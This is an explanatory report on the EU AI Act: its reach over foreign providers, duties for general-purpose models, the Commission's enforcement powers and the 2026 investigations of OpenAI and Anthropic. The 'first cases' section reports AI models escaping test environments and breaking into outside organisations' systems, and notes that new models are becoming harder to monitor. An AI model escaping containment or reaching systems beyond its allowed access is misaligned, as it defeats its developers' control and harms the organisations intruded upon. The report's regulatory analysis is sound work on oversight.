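The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The current text is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model (one that can do many tasks, such as Claude) on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time as part of a business, even if the provider charges nothing.

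The EU's AI Act can apply to a model that stays on a server in Oregon. The law firm Freshfields lists the Commission's examples of ways to place a model on the market, which include an API, a cloud service, a chatbot on a website and a public repository. The American dispute over whether remote use counts as an export hardly arises in Europe, because the Act regulates supplying a model for use, whether or not anything crosses a border.

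Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work) outside the Union if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", even if they sell no AI in Europe. Recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the example of a European company that contracts work out to a foreign one. Suppose a bank in Munich sends job applications to a firm in Manila, which ranks them with an AI system and returns the ranking. The Act applies to the Manila firm, so the bank can't avoid the rules by outsourcing.

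It is less clear how far this clause goes. The recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union, while the article requires only that somebody uses it there. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024), a law firm's note, says that this difference matters and that the clause is much broader than its equivalent in EU data protection law, which covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the Union or monitor them. Read literally, the clause would cover an American consultant who used AI to write a report for a client in Chicago, if the client forwarded it to Lyon. The narrower reading, which requires intent, is more sensible, but a recital can only help to interpret an article, not override it.

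The clause also has less effect on the leading models than its breadth suggests. It applies to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, whereas the duties on general-purpose models apply only if a provider places the model on the market.

| What the foreign company does | Relevant clause | Rules that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Sells Europeans access to its model | Article 2(1)(a) | General-purpose models |
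| Publishes weights that Europeans can download | Article 2(1)(a) | General-purpose models, with exemptions for some open-source ones |
| Runs a system abroad whose output is used in Europe | Article 2(1)(c) | AI systems |
| Tests an unreleased model in its own offices abroad | Disputed | Possibly none |

Many of the rules for AI systems don't apply yet either. The July amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027, so the firm in Manila has few duties until then.

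### What providers have to do

All providers of general-purpose models must document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Stricter duties apply to models that might cause large-scale harm, for example by helping with cyberattacks or escaping human control. The Act presumes this "systemic risk" when a model's training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft export controls. inno3's *Open source and AI* counts about a dozen suppliers with models above 10^25, including DeepSeek, although by DeepSeek's own figures, training V3 took only a third of that amount. The Commission can add models to this category or remove them.

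Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, and protect the models from theft and tampering. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, also requires providers to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply.

Most foreign providers must also appoint a representative in the Union, which gives the Commission someone there to question. Mätzler, whose firm provides representatives, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies to have appointed one already.

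### The Commission's powers

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission alone supervises these models, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, extends this role to most products that a developer builds on its own model. OpenAI therefore deals with one regulator over ChatGPT instead of 27 national ones, and cannot seek out the most lenient one.

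The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for source code, weights and access to the computers that host the model, up to everything the provider's own employees can see. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company doesn't learn what the evaluators tried. The US government got access to Anthropic's models through the June settlement, whereas the Commission can demand access by formal decision, at least to models on the EU market.

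If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

For a large provider, losing the European market is a much bigger threat than the fine. If a company makes a fifth of its sales in Europe, the largest possible fine would equal 15% of a year's European sales, or about eight weeks' worth. A ban would cost it all its European sales for as long as it lasted.

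In urgent cases, the Commission may also keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if the provider appears to have broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. This is the closest European equivalent to Lutnick's letter of June, but the Commission can act only on published grounds. Before imposing a fine, it must also send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

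The Commission may lack the staff to use all these powers. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 people in the office were working on AI safety in June 2026. The Commission can hire outside experts, but it has to consider whether they had contracts with any provider in the previous year, which could rule out many of the people who know these models best. Signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complain that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the Union to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

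### The first cases

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and got into the systems of three outside organisations.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests were therefore partly a general check on compliance, but OpenAI and Anthropic soon faced more pointed questions. According to a report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which it found insufficient. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected the Union and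 what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies, so there was still no formal case. Opening one would show that the Commission was considering a fine, but would add little to its investigative powers, because it can use most of them beforehand.

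The Act has already had some effect without a formal case. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office as well as to the public. American companies are also answering questions from EU officials about how they run their internal tests.

### Whether the Act covers internal tests

Both incidents happened during testing, and Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a provider places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Küsters points to this exemption in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* and adds that the duty to report serious incidents is also tied to market access. On this view, the Commission has no authority over an unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory in California, even if it attacks a company in Paris.

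The same article keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the law's scope. The Act defines such testing as something a provider does outside the laboratory to gather data on how a system performs. An accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well, even though it involved Hugging Face's real systems.

Another reply depends on how the company was using the model. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out arguments for applying the Act to AI that a company uses only internally. In its summary of the paper, Apollo Research reads Article 2(8) as exempting only what happens before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, the exemption would have ended if engineers were already using the model for their daily work. But the definition of "putting into service" covers a company's own use only "in the Union" and only for AI systems. The argument is therefore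 stronger for a developer whose staff in Dublin use the system, or receive its output, than for one that keeps it in San Francisco.

The Commission's best argument is that Article 55 already binds OpenAI and Anthropic, whatever the status of the escaped model, because they sell other models in Europe that carry systemic risk. The article requires them to assess and reduce risks that may come from the development, sale or use of such models. An escape during testing is evidence that a company did this badly. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which suggests that officials are considering this argument. OpenAI could answer that its duties concern the models it sells and that this was a different one. That answer would be weaker if OpenAI later released the escaped model, or another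 developed from it, in Europe.

The exemption in Article 2(8) covers only the period before release, so it also helps Anthropic less if the Claude model in its incidents was already on sale. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face incident had to be reported but that future incidents may not have to be.

If the companies' reading prevails, the Act will not cover some of the most dangerous models. A developer could keep its strongest model for its own research and sell Europeans a weaker one, and it would have to report to the Commission only on the weaker model.

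### What the threat of exclusion is worth

The Commission can stop a company from selling a model in Europe but can't force it to offer one. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release in the EU its next Llama models that could handle images, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its dispute was mainly with data protection authorities over training on Facebook and Instagram posts, and the AI Act's duties on models had not yet begun. The licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 then withheld rights to these models from people and companies based in the EU, though Europeans could still use products that others had built with them.

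More often, companies have delayed a product. Google opened its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries in May 2023 and to the EU two months later. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones about five months after American ones. Even Meta launched its AI assistant in the EU in March 2025, after a delay of about nine months. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in May 2023 that the company would leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but said within days that it had no plans to leave.

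These examples support the usual reply to warnings that firms will withdraw, which is that firms seldom abandon a market this large. Once a company has built a model, it can earn a lot more by selling it in Europe too, and complying adds only a modest cost. But the reply is a little weaker for AI than for ordinary software, because each customer uses scarce compute. A provider that is short of chips could sell the same capacity in Japan, for example, so leaving Europe would cost it less than its European sales suggest.

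Companies often apply European rules worldwide because keeping two versions of a product is expensive, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. For AI, the effect is probably stronger for duties that concern training and testing than for those that affect release dates or access. A developer trains and tests a model once, so any improvement it makes for the Commission benefits users everywhere, but it can easily vary release dates and access by country.

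Europe's dependence on American models makes the Commission less likely to ban one. A ban would do to European hospitals and companies what the American order did in June, which the Commission complained about. In July, Virkkunen told reporters that models with strong hacking abilities must be safe and that "Europeans must have access to use them" (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). She is responsible for enforcing the Act, and may not always be able to secure both safety and access. In the action plan, the European Commission (2026) also promised to help European organisations get advanced AI for cyber defence. For Mythos, the EU's cybersecurity agency had to rely on an offer of access from Anthropic. The Commission can't require Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to European defenders, and Washington has had a say in which of them may receive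 it.

However, European customers depend more on American models as a group than on any one American company. If the Commission excluded Anthropic alone, most of its customers could move to OpenAI or Google, and Anthropic might never win them back. So the threat of exclusion is fairly credible against one provider, but much less so against several at once. The first two cases would involve two of the three strongest providers, which weakens the threat.

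The US government could also retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. European plans for independent AI depend on those chips. The Commission has good reason to seek better testing, faster reporting and more access for its evaluators, and to reserve a ban for cases where the danger is obvious even to Europeans who use the model.

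The Commission has the least power over developers that give their models away. A Chinese company that publishes weights in a public repository has placed a model on the EU market, but it may earn almost nothing in Europe and have no assets there to pay a fine. The Commission could order it to withdraw the model, and a large repository would probably take down the files, but this would not remove the copies that Europeans had already downloaded.
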